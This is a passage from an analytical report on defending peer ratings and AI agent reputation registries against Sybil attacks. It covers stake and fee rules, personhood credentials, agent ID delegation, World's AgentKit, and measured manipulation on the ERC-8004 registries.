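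A convex rule gives people a reason to keep their stake together, but it favours large holders. Under a linear rule, splitting stake brings neither gain nor loss, so an attacker who wants several accounts for another purpose, such as making a crowd look larger, can open them without penalty.

### An oracle with two weighting rules

Astraea, a 2018 oracle design, uses linear weights to answer true-or-false questions for blockchains. Voters put up a small stake and receive a random question, while certifiers put up more and choose theirs. If the two groups' majorities agree, their shared answer is accepted, and everyone who voted the other way forfeits their stake. If the majorities disagree, the certifiers lose their stakes and the voters get theirs back.

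*Truthful Decentralized Blockchain Oracles* (Cai, Irtija and colleagues, 2021) identifies two weaknesses. Voters neither gain nor lose by splitting their stake, and a voter who expects to be in the minority does better by voting against her own opinion. A later version asks for pairs of questions with opposite answers, which discourages people from always voting "true", but both weaknesses remain.

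The paper's own design, like Prelec's truth serum, asks each voter for an answer and a forecast of the other voters' answers. Voters earn points if their forecast predicts the answer of a randomly chosen voter, and more points if it is close to the average forecast of those who gave the same answer as they did. The voters with the highest scores share the reward. Honest voters in the minority can therefore earn as much as those in the majority.

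The design uses a concave rule to count votes and a convex rule to share out the reward. Splitting a stake thus buys more votes but costs the attacker some of its reward. In one of their examples, 30 honest voters stake 1 each, and 90% of voters hold the opinion that the attacker wants to defeat. Getting its preferred answer is worth 50 to the attacker, the whole reward is 10, and each account after the first costs 0.3. For an attacker with a stake of 21, square-root votes and squared rewards work out as follows:

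| | One account with 21 | 21 accounts with 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 13% | 41% |
| Chance of getting its preferred answer | Almost 0 | 18% |
| Expected value of the answer | 0 | 8.8 |
| Income from the reward | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Cost of accounts | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Expected total | 9.3 | 6.8 |

The attack is unprofitable, and Cai and colleagues find that it becomes profitable only when the attacker holds more than about 41% of the stake. However, this is in large part because the extra accounts cost money. If they were free, the attacker with 21 accounts would expect a payoff of 12.8 and would go ahead.

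The same settings fail on a contested question. Suppose 55% of voters disagree with the attacker. Splitting a stake of 10 across ten accounts raises the attacker's chance of success from about 50% to about 86%, which is worth about 18 and costs about 8. Cai and colleagues propose offering a reward comparable to what the attacker stands to gain from the answer, which is the expensive solution that the plumber site faced.

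In the example above, every voter shares the reward regardless of their peer prediction score, so the scores give nobody a reason to be honest. Cai and colleagues also test a version that pays only the top 10% of voters by score, and on the lopsided question the attack is again profitable only for an attacker with more than about 40% of the stake. But their proof shows that honesty gives the highest average score, which may not give a voter the best chance of finishing in the top 10%.

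Suppose everyone who answers "true" gives an honest forecast of 90%. If one of them forecasts 95% instead, she beats all the rest whenever her randomly chosen voter answered "true", which happens 90% of the time. The honest voters mostly tie with each other and need a lucky draw to win. A principal with many accounts could try several such forecasts at once.

### Wagers that ignore the number of accounts

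Linear stakes can give a much stronger guarantee of honest reporting if someone eventually learns the truth. In a wagering mechanism, participants put money into a pot along with their forecasts, and the operator divides the pot after the event. In *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) included Sybil-proofness among their requirements. If several accounts make the same forecast, moving money between them, merging them or adding more accounts must change neither their combined payout nor anyone else's.

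Their solution scores each forecast between 0 and 1 and pays a participant

wager × (1 + own score − average score),

where the average gives each score a weight equal to the wager behind it. Suppose Alice wagers $10 on an 80% chance of rain and Ben wagers $30 on a 50% chance. Under a common scoring rule, if it rains, Alice scores 0.96 and Ben 0.75. The weighted average is about 0.80, so Alice gets $11.58 and Ben gets $28.42. If Ben had used three accounts with $10 each, they would have received the same $28.42 between them.

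Lambert and colleagues proved that, if payouts are smooth, only payments of this form are Sybil-proof and satisfy four other conditions. The operator must always break even, treat everyone alike and reward honest forecasts, and a participant who improves her own expected payout must never improve anyone else's. With these payments, a group that shares its earnings also does best when every member is honest. Unlike the Jurca and Faltings payments, they don't require the operator to guess how many accounts an attacker has.

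One weakness is that people who know nothing about the event can profit from other people's disagreement. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that some forecasts earn a guaranteed profit. In the rain example, an agent that knew nothing about the weather but saw the other two bets could wager $10 on a 57.5% chance and gain about 13 cents whether or not it rained.

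The larger obstacle is that peer-based measurement has no independent record of the outcome, such as a rain gauge. Suppose the participants decide by a stake-weighted vote whether it rained. Ben holds three-quarters of the money, so he can forecast a 0% chance of rain, vote that it stayed dry and receive $34.80 even if it rained. Splitting money among several identities still doesn't change the total payment, but the payments now reward whoever controls the vote.

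### Convex rules and pooling

Linear weights neither reward nor penalise splitting stake across identities, while a convex rule penalises it. But a convex rule also rewards people for combining their stake with other people's.

Suppose 20 reporters each stake 10 and share a reward in proportion to the squares of their stakes. Each receives 5%. If ten of them pool their money in one account, its weight is 100² = 10,000, while the other ten have a combined weight of 1,000. The pool gets 91% of the reward with half of the stake, so each of its members earns about 9%, almost twice as much as before. The other ten now earn less than 1% each, which gives them a strong reason to join the pool.

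This damages the measurement even if nobody intends an attack. Ten people who could have reported separately now submit one report, and whoever runs the pool decides what it contains. The rule has replaced independent reporters with a single principal, which Sybil defences are supposed to prevent.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their convex reward may make the rich richer, and they suggest a maximum stake per account. The limit helps, but the rule then can't discourage someone who has reached the maximum from opening a second account.

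A more elaborate rule may not solve the problem. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a prize among bidders who each privately know what it is worth to them. They required a rule that always gives away the whole prize, treats bidders alike, charges nothing for a bid of zero, makes honest bidding the best strategy and gives no one a reason to add a fake bidder. The only rule that meets these conditions is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder takes the whole prize and pays the second-highest bid.

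Sharing the prize according to a convex function of the bids can deter fake bidders, but it gives bidders a reason to misstate what the prize is worth to them. The theorem doesn't rule out a better design for oracles, because reporting to an oracle differs from bidding for a prize. Pan and colleagues also found rules that spread the prize more widely, but these only ensure that using a fake bidder is unprofitable on average when everyone else is honest.

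### Who decides on slashing

The best argument for stake over fees is that honest reporters get their stake back. They can therefore afford to lock up far more than they could pay in fees, and the operator can threaten attackers with losing their whole stake.

The earlier fee condition shows how much this could help. Let S be the stake per account, and let r be the cost of locking up each dollar. The operator slashes a fake with probability d and an honest reporter, by mistake, with probability e. Honest reporters stay if (e + r)S is no more than b, so the largest attack that the stake can deter is worth

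m × [b × (d + r)/(e + r) − w].

Suppose the plumber site catches half of all fakes, wrongly slashes 1% of honest clients, and locking up money costs 1%. It can then demand a stake of $70, which deters a four-fake attack worth up to about $139, while a fee deters one worth up to $1.18. If the site is as likely to slash an honest client as a fake, d equals e and the formula gives $1.18 again, so the whole advantage of stake comes from the site's ability to tell fakes from honest clients.

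Friedman and Resnick noted in 2001 that a forfeitable bond needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, while a fee doesn't. Blockchain designs often let other participants decide instead. Astraea, for example, takes stakes from those who disagree with the majority. A Sybil attacker can manipulate such a decision just as it can manipulate a rating.

Suppose a good plumber has ten clients, nine satisfied and one not. Each stakes $100, and the site takes the stakes of those who disagree with the majority and shares them among the rest. If a rival adds four fake clients that report "bad", the majority is still "good" and the rival loses $400. But the dissatisfied client also loses her $100 for telling the truth. Next time she may report what she expects the others to say.

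If the rival adds nine fakes, "bad" reports outnumber "good" ones ten to nine. The nine satisfied clients lose $900 in total, and the rival gets back its own $900 plus $810 of theirs. Raising the stake makes a failed attack more expensive but a successful one more profitable. Burning the forfeited money would remove the profit, but the honest clients would still lose their stakes and the false rating would stand.

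In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, one contributor proposed a similar idea for agent registries called "Reputation Collateral", in which each agent posts a stake that increases with the value of the jobs it takes. If a client complained and a majority of independent validators agreed, the registry would burn part of the stake and pay the rest to the client. The contributor argued that ten thousand fake agents would then need ten thousand times the capital.

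This holds for the agents, but the scheme also depends on independent validators and needs some other way to establish their independence. An attacker who controls most of the validators can protect its own agents. It can also pose as a client, complain about an honest competitor and collect part of the competitor's stake. The proposal lets agents trade or lend the reputation they have earned, so a new attacker could buy a good record.

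Choosing validators at random, as VeriLLM does with its verifiers, makes it harder for an attacker to control a particular decision. In a large pool, an attacker with a fifth of the places gets a majority on about 0.6% of ten-member panels, compared with 38% for an attacker with half of the places. If places in the pool depend on stake, the protection therefore depends on how widely stake is spread among principals.

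### How concentrated stake is

A few participants often hold much of the stake. *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* examined ten prominent blockchains and found voting weight concentrated among a small number of validators, the participants who confirm transactions. A computer can check the records they confirm, but concentration is more worrying where stake decides a matter of opinion, because there is less evidence to expose a false majority.

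Bittensor, a network that rewards participants for supplying AI services and for scoring them, comes closer to peer-based measurement. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) compares the network's concentration with Bitcoin's. Its measures include the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, and the smallest share of wallets that could collude to take majority control of each of the network's markets.

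Both measures count wallets, and one principal can own many of them. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues proved in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) that the Gini coefficient isn't Sybil-proof. Suppose one principal holds 60 tokens in one wallet and 40 others hold one token each. The Gini coefficient is high, and a single wallet has majority control. If the principal splits the tokens evenly across 60 wallets, all 100 wallets hold one token each and the Gini coefficient falls to zero. Controlling the network now appears to require 51 colluding wallets, although the same principal still controls it alone.

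## Certifying who stands behind each agent

Certification aims to prevent participants from opening second accounts at all, whereas fees and stake make those accounts expensive. An authority outside the system checks who the participants are and gives each of them only one credential. The main argument for such an authority comes from Douceur's 2002 paper, which argued that participants who know each other only through messages can't work out for themselves how many of them there are.

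### Testing and vouching without an authority

Douceur considers a network member who wants to know whether two identities belong to different entities. Her only options are to ask an authority she trusts, test the identities herself, or rely on other members who have tested them.

Two entities can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one entity couldn't do alone. Douceur gives three examples, each of which uses up a different resource:

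- The member asks everyone to identify themselves and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short time.
- She sends each identity a large block of unique data to store, then asks for small pieces of it back.
- She gives each identity a random number y and asks for two more, x and z, such that a hash of all three ends in n binary zeros. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the only way to find x and z is trial and error. With n = 30 this takes about a billion attempts, but she can check the answer in one step.

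Such tests have to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so an attacker with a thousand times that member's computing power can pass as a thousand members. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also pass under one name and then reuse the same computer to pass under others. The storage test can prevent this reuse by never ending, but it then fills most of every honest member's disk.

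Fees and stake are also resource tests, with money as the resource. A dollar spent or locked up for one account isn't available for the next, so an attacker can't use the same money to pass the test repeatedly. An attacker with more money can still fund more accounts.

Vouching has similar problems. Suppose the member accepts any identity that five accepted identities vouch for. One attacker with the resources of six minimally equipped members can get five identities through the tests, and those five can then vouch for an unlimited number of others.

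Even an attacker with no more resources than anyone else can succeed if members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can take the test from five members at a time, using a new name for each group, and end up with 200 identities that each have five honest vouchers. A system that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile entity in 600.

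Douceur concludes that a network without an authority is safe only if all entities have nearly equal resources, everyone tests every identity at the same time, and accepting an identity requires more vouchers than there are faulty entities. He thinks no large network can meet these conditions. AI agents make them even less realistic, because a principal can rent extra computing power whenever a test begins.

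The argument is about telling entities apart, so it doesn't rule out systems such as SumUp, which limit the combined influence of fakes without identifying them. But those systems need trust that is hard for an attacker to win. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, but adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring each entity gets only one certificate. In practice someone has to check this by hand or in person, which is slow and may be costly. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

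Some operators depend on an authority they did not choose. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the system's protection against Sybil attacks, even with no change to the system.

Community Notes, in which X users rate the notes that others attach to posts, depends on phone companies in a similar way. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, cite its rule that each contributor must have a unique phone number, which is meant to keep out fake accounts. In their view, one person can collect phone numbers so easily that different numbers don't show that two accounts belong to different people.

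### One account per person, without a name

A personhood credential replaces the phone number with something much harder to get twice. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace what she does with it from one service to another. Suppose that Alice wants to review her plumber on a site that asks for a credential:

1. Alice applies to an issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't given her a credential before. It can do this with a passport, an iris scan or fingerprint, or people it already trusts who know her.
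2. Her phone creates a private key, which never leaves the phone, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer can record that Alice's passport has already produced a credential without recording which key is hers.
3. When Alice opens her account, the phone sends the review site a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on this list."
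4. The phone also combines the private key with the site's name to calculate an identifier, known as a nullifier, and proves that it did so correctly. The result is the same every time Alice uses this site. The site can't work backwards from it to her key.
5. The site stores the identifier and refuses to open a second account with the same one.

Alice's key produces a different identifier on a restaurant site. Even if both sites and the issuer pool their records, they can't use the credential to link her two accounts. Designers of digital cash used the same technique to stop people from spending a coin twice.

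The design relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people in the physical world or break the cryptography. Software can already fake a selfie with a driving licence, so enrolment needs some offline step. A passport can provide one because its holder had to go through a physical process to get it. Enrolment by vouching is weaker because someone with several separate groups of friends may be able to get a separate credential through each group.

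Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person one credential, because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power. A site that accepts three issuers then lets one person open as many as three accounts. In the earlier example, with ten honest clients, the plumber's rival needed four fakes to make a satisfied client lie, so the site could safely accept at most three issuers, though larger sites can accept more.

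### Tying many agents to one principal

Alice may want an agent to write the review for her, and a company may want forty agents to report on the services they use. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly each separate chat session or running copy. An instance's ID contains a unique identifier and can link to other information, such as past incidents and the instances that created it. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly requires IDs to stay distinct when someone clones an agent, and gives each sub-agent a verifiable link to its parent.

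These links can connect any number of agents to one credential. Alice signs a statement that a particular agent's key may review plumbers for her until the end of the month. If the agent starts two helpers, it signs a narrower statement for each. A helper sends its review with Alice's statement and the one the agent signed for it, and the site follows the signatures back to Alice's credential and her identifier on that site.

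If someone copies the agent along with its key, the site treats the copy as the same agent. A copy with a new key needs a new signed statement, which also traces back to Alice. She therefore appears as one principal however many copies she makes.

This works only if nobody can alter an ID on its way to the site, forge one in Alice's name, or attach her agent's genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and each thing the agent submits.

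According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the tokens that existing login systems use to let software into a web service can't connect an agent's activity across services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. Separate accounts can also hide a common owner. The same paper describes a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating many fake accounts to stream it.

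A chain of signatures is also only as reliable as the identity at its start. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a delegation layer that ties an agent's actions to a human for a limited time, and it assumes that attackers can copy models at negligible cost. However, it identifies the human through existing logins or self-made identifiers, and one person can have many of these. Four agents linked to four of the rival's email accounts would still look like four clients. The ERC-8004 identity registry has the same gap because it names agents without checking that their owners are distinct.

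### Credentials already in use

The largest test so far comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that verifies people by scanning their irises with a device called an Orb. In March 2026, World released AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to AI agents, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. AgentKit works with x402, the payment system behind the Anduin data.

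Exa's *World AgentKit* page shows how one service uses it. Exa sells web searches to AI agents and gives each verified human 100 free requests a month, shared among all the agents that person backs. When an agent requests a search, Exa replies with a demand for payment and a challenge, which the agent signs with its wallet. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in the AgentBook register, and receives an anonymous number that stands for the human behind the agent. If that human has free requests left, the search goes ahead without payment; otherwise, the agent has to pay.

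Exa's offer of free searches is a working example of counting per principal. Agents with the same human behind them share one allowance, so starting another agent doesn't increase it. But a free search is worth very little, so the offer doesn't show whether the system would withstand someone who could gain thousands of dollars from a false rating.

It also seems to offer less privacy than Adler and colleagues require. Any server can look up a wallet in AgentBook. If every server gets the same number for the same human, as Exa's description suggests, services could compare records and link that person's agents without learning the person's name.

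Other services have adopted the tools. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, reserves some browsers for agents with a verified human behind them. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw among the agents that people can connect. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World added tools for banks in October.

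Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID* relies on passports instead of irises. It gives each agent a non-transferable token backed by a zero-knowledge proof about its owner's passport. Its sample code sets a "sybilLimit" of three, apparently the number of agents a service will accept from one person.

Common standards are less developed. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Two proposals have been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but only as drafts that expire after six months. The published version of the *Agent Identity Registry* expired on 24 November 2026, and that of the *Agent Identity Protocol* expires on 12 December.

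The *Agent Identity Protocol* uses chains of delegation and avoids central identity providers. Such a protocol can show who authorised an agent but, by Douceur's argument, not that two agents have different people behind them, unless some authority has checked those people first.

### Counting principals in a rating

Certification helps a rating only if the site changes how it counts. Suppose that the plumber's rival has four accounts that report "bad", and that credentials reveal their common owner. The site doesn't have to ban three of them. It can choose Alice's reference report by first picking a principal at random and then picking one of that principal's reports. It can also pay each principal once and never compare two reports from the same principal. With ten honest clients, the earlier prices and probabilities give:

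| | Four accounts counted separately | Four accounts counted as one principal |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's share of Alice's references | 31% | 10% |
| Alice's expected pay for "good" after good work | $0.93 | $1.21 |
| Alice's expected pay for "bad" after good work | $1.04 | $0.57 |
| Rival's total pay | $4.43 | $0.66 |
| Published share of "good" reports | 54% | 68% |

Alice has a reason to tell the truth again, and the rating moves most of the way back to the honest 75%. The rival can restore the attack only by finding three accomplices.

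Under the multi-task rules, fake accounts that all give the same arbitrary answer earn points only when the site compares them with each other. If the site never compares two accounts with the same principal, the fakes earn nothing.

Counting each principal once discards information when a company's forty agents have had forty real experiences. The site could give a principal with several confirmed transactions more weight, such as the square root of the number of transactions. Certification prevents the account-splitting that defeated square-root weights for stake. Forty transactions would then count as about 6.3 reports. That is 6% of Alice's references on a site with 100 other clients, but 41% on a site with only ten, which is enough to make her lie if the company does.

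The site also has to decide where an identifier applies. If Alice had a new one for each plumber, nobody could see which plumbers she had hired, but the site couldn't use multi-task rules, because it wouldn't know which answers were hers. The identifier has to stay the same throughout one measurement. If several marketplaces feed their reviews into a single score, they have to share the identifier, or one person could count once per marketplace. A restaurant site that doesn't contribute to the score should get a different one.

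### Lost credentials and company groups

Revoking a person's credential can be harder than revoking an agent's authorisation. If a thief steals an agent's key, the principal can cancel that agent's authorisation and leave the others in place. But if Alice loses her phone, the issuer has to cancel her old credential, and it won't know which one to cancel if it protected her privacy by not recording which key was hers. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly so that a lost one soon stops working.

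Replacing a lost credential can make Sybil attacks possible again. Alice's new private key produces a new identifier, so the plumber site counts her as a new person. A rival who reported his credential lost three times could end up with four accounts. The site could count only reviews whose credentials are still valid, but then honest reviews would disappear unless their writers kept renewing their credentials. The issuer could instead base the identifier on something permanent, such as passport data, but anyone who held the same data might be able to recalculate the identifier and trace her.

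Companies need a separate rule, because Chan and colleagues (2025) allow an agent to belong to a corporation as well as to a human. If a site counts each corporation once, one owner can register forty corporations and be counted forty times. If it counts the people who authorise the agents, a firm with 10,000 employees can be counted 10,000 times.

One workable rule would require each agent credential to name both the company and the person who authorised the agent. The site would count agents as one principal if the same person authorised them or if their companies were under common control. An owner using forty companies to pose as forty principals would then also need forty people to authorise the agents. The rule would sometimes wrongly combine agents, such as those of unrelated clients whose accountant authorised them all.

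Somebody also has to verify who controls each company. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) names GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide register of company identifiers, among the organisations now working on trust in agents. The register records a company's corporate parents if they include it in their consolidated accounts. These records would connect most subsidiaries of a large firm, but not forty companies that one person owns directly.

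### Renting out a credential

A person who never reviews plumbers loses little by letting a buyer use her place on the plumber site. Privacy makes the deal safer for her, because a ban there won't follow her to other services. Delegation makes it easier, because she can keep her private key and authorise the buyer's agent with a signed statement that looks the same as one for her own assistant. Under Exa's instructions for AgentKit, for instance, a verified person registers an agent by giving its wallet address and approving the request once in World's app. A non-transferable token doesn't prevent this, because the buyer can control the agent from the start.

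There is little direct evidence on this trade, but related markets are well established. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market in registering online accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots, and criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use their credentials without limit.

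A limit doesn't stop people from renting credentials, but it makes each one useful only once per site. Suppose the rival has his own credential and can rent others for $20 each, an illustrative figure. The three he needs cost $60, and his four accounts earn $4.43, so he profits only if ruining the plumber is worth more than about $56 to him. An entry fee could deter only attacks worth up to $1.18, because honest clients had to pay it too.

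The protection therefore depends on the rental price, which could be much lower than $20 where people are poor or have no use for the site themselves. Short expiry dates and repeated face or iris checks raise the price, because the owner has to take part each time. Sharing one allowance among all of a person's agents also raises it, since someone who rents out her allowance can't use it herself.

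Coercion is harder to deal with. An employer could order fifty workers to authorise the firm's agents without paying them the market price. If the credentials named the firm, the site could group them, but the employer would have good reason to make the workers sign as private customers. Repeated checks wouldn't help workers who had to comply each time. They would need a way to cancel an authorisation secretly, but the employer may find out when the agent suddenly stops working.

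### Privacy and exclusion

Critics of digital identity worry that a credential for reviewing plumbers will become a record of everything a person does online. Separate identifiers reduce this risk, but websites can still recognise Alice by her browser or email address, as they already do. Adler and colleagues point out that a government that issues credentials might force services to hand over their records. They argue that even then, nobody should be able to use the records to trace people.

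Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss a less private arrangement, in which a trusted intermediary knows who is behind each agent and reveals the name when there is good reason, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This arrangement makes sense for an agent that signs contracts or moves large sums. The operator of a rating site only needs to know whether two reports have the same principal, so collecting names would add risk without benefit.

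The strongest reply to the privacy critics is that doing nothing may be worse for privacy, because a site overwhelmed by fake accounts may start requiring identity documents from everyone. Adler and colleagues note that two Chinese government bodies had already proposed a national system to link online activity to legal identities.

Exclusion is a more immediate problem. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to the same paper. Briefly's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity* reports that World claims to have verified nearly 18 million people with nearly 1,000 Orbs. That is three times its total in July 2024, but only about one person in 450 worldwide. World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's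 "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

Issuers that use different methods can reach more people, though each additional issuer may give an attacker another account. A site can also keep accepting reports from people without credentials. Chan and colleagues similarly recommended in 2024 that AI systems without IDs should still be able to use services.

The plumber site could cap uncertified reports at a combined 10% of the references. An attacker with a million uncertified fake accounts and one certified account would then supply only 19% of Alice's references, well below the 28% needed to make her lie about good work. Honest people without credentials could still report, but the attacker's reports could far outnumber theirs.

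### Dishonest issuers and dishonest people

Douceur's argument explains why a system needs an authority, but it gives no reason to trust that authority. For example, TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues (2025) report that one study found websites with TRUSTe's certificate to be significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

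A corrupt issuer of personhood credentials could add keys for a thousand invented people to its list of valid keys. The zero-knowledge proofs that protect real people's privacy would also hide the invented ones, because a site can't see which key on the list belongs to which account. Auditors could compare the number of keys with the number of people enrolled, and a site could limit the share of its references that come from any one issuer.

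How an issuer makes money also matters. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes how World offered people cryptocurrency to scan their irises. Payment brings in users quickly, but some may care little about the credential and be willing to rent it out. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, warn that ties to a cryptocurrency can complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users. They also state that their paper doesn't endorse World ID.

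Even a perfect issuer certifies only that Alice is one person. She can still lie, take a bribe or approve everything her agent writes without reading it. But a credential limits how long a known liar can continue. If the site bans her, she can return under a new name only through the few extra accounts that other issuers allow. This is the irreplaceable pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick wanted.

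A credential helps a site much less if the site's real clients have already learned to report "bad" every time. It also doesn't show that two principals' agents reached their opinions independently, since both agents may run the same model.

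## What identities cost and what fake reporters have done

Most designers accept that fake reporters can distort a score, but they disagree about whether attacks are so cheap and common that an open system fails unless it checks who its reporters are. Supporters of certified identity expect fake accounts to overwhelm open ratings, while the designers of open agent registries expect readers to filter out the fakes. Evidence from registries, account sellers and review sites shows that unfiltered open scores cost almost nothing to manipulate and that suspicious reporting is common. Identity checks may not be the only defense, though, since requiring a purchase also seems to reduce fakes.

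### How the ERC-8004 registries work

The most detailed evidence about AI agents comes from ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries. An owner who registers an agent in the Identity Registry receives a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent. Clients rate the agent in the Reputation Registry. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had no confirmed deployment on the main blockchains by May 2026.

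A rating consists of a number and up to two tags that name what it measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". It can also link to a file with evidence, such as a payment record. Clients can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible. The registry's only check on who is rating is to reject ratings from an agent's registered owner or operator, and an owner can get around that by opening another wallet.

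In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025, an agent had to authorise each client before the client could rate it. A later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The registry that went live has neither restriction. Authorisation prevented strangers from attacking an agent they had never dealt with, but it also let a bad agent refuse to authorise its critics. It couldn't stop owners from approving their own fake clients, as the later draft acknowledged.

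### A reputation for less than a cent

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues collected every agent registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. Their data cover 173,473 agents, from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

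A client who submits a rating pays only the transaction fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many extra ratings of 100 would raise an agent's average to 90, their example of a trust threshold. The median agent on each chain needed one, so raising a typical agent's average to 90 with a fake rating cost a single fee. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

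An attacker can ruin a reputation for the same price. The registry accepts values as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, and its summary function returns a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. For example, suppose an agent has 20 honest ratings that average 60. One rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 60 = 690 raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

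Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the attacker could submit more ratings instead. They would need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, or 60 in the example, which would cost 16 cents on Base. A median protects a score only while honest ratings outnumber fakes. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum and 4.3 on Base, so three to five fakes would often be a majority.

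There is little sign that anyone has used extreme values to attack an agent. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 recorded an agent's revenue in dollars. The standard allows this, so an average can combine revenue of $1,600 with a satisfaction score of 80. Some clients also used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale under the same tag.

Xiong and colleagues looked at payments to agents on Base to see whether these scores were worth attacking. Among agents with traceable payments, the median had received 70 cents, 259 times the median cost of an attack. A fee of a fraction of a cent therefore deters almost nobody who has something to gain. But 70 cents is a small amount, and it is an agent's total income rather than the extra profit from a false score. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

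### How reliable the Sybil flags are

Xiong and colleagues flagged most of the reviewers on all three chains as likely Sybils:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
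| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A new wallet can't submit a rating until someone sends it currency for the fee. Xiong and colleagues therefore traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They treated reviewers with a common source as one suspected group, even if the reviewers were on different chains.

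A shared funding source suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Cryptocurrency exchanges can pay many unrelated customers from one account, and the published method doesn't mention excluding such accounts. A company that gives each customer's agent its first few cents would also make those customers look like a single group. The test can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate. Calculating one would require a sample of reviewers whose real owners were known.

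Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common source submitted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

Flagged reviewers on Ethereum also concentrated on agents that a customer might hire. They had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a service, but only 9% of those with no registration file. When an agent that offered a service also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised its score by a median of 16 points. Paid or self-made praise would produce this pattern.

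The motive is much less clear on the other two chains. On BSC, 20 wallets with one source submitted 21,863 ratings, about 74% of the chain's total, nearly three-quarters of them scores of 70. For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of nine points on BSC and barely changed them on Base. Someone may have been attacking competitors, but a testing service that scored every agent by script would leave similar records. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 11,618 agents that had no registration file. Without that file, nobody can find out how to use an agent, so it is hard to see who would profit from its good score.

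Payment records provide a check that doesn't depend on the funding traces. On each chain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came without declared evidence of a payment or task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made the kind of digital-dollar payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. So even if many of the flags are wrong, most ratings on Base came from accounts with no sign of an x402 purchase. Some of these reviewers may have used free services or paid in another way.

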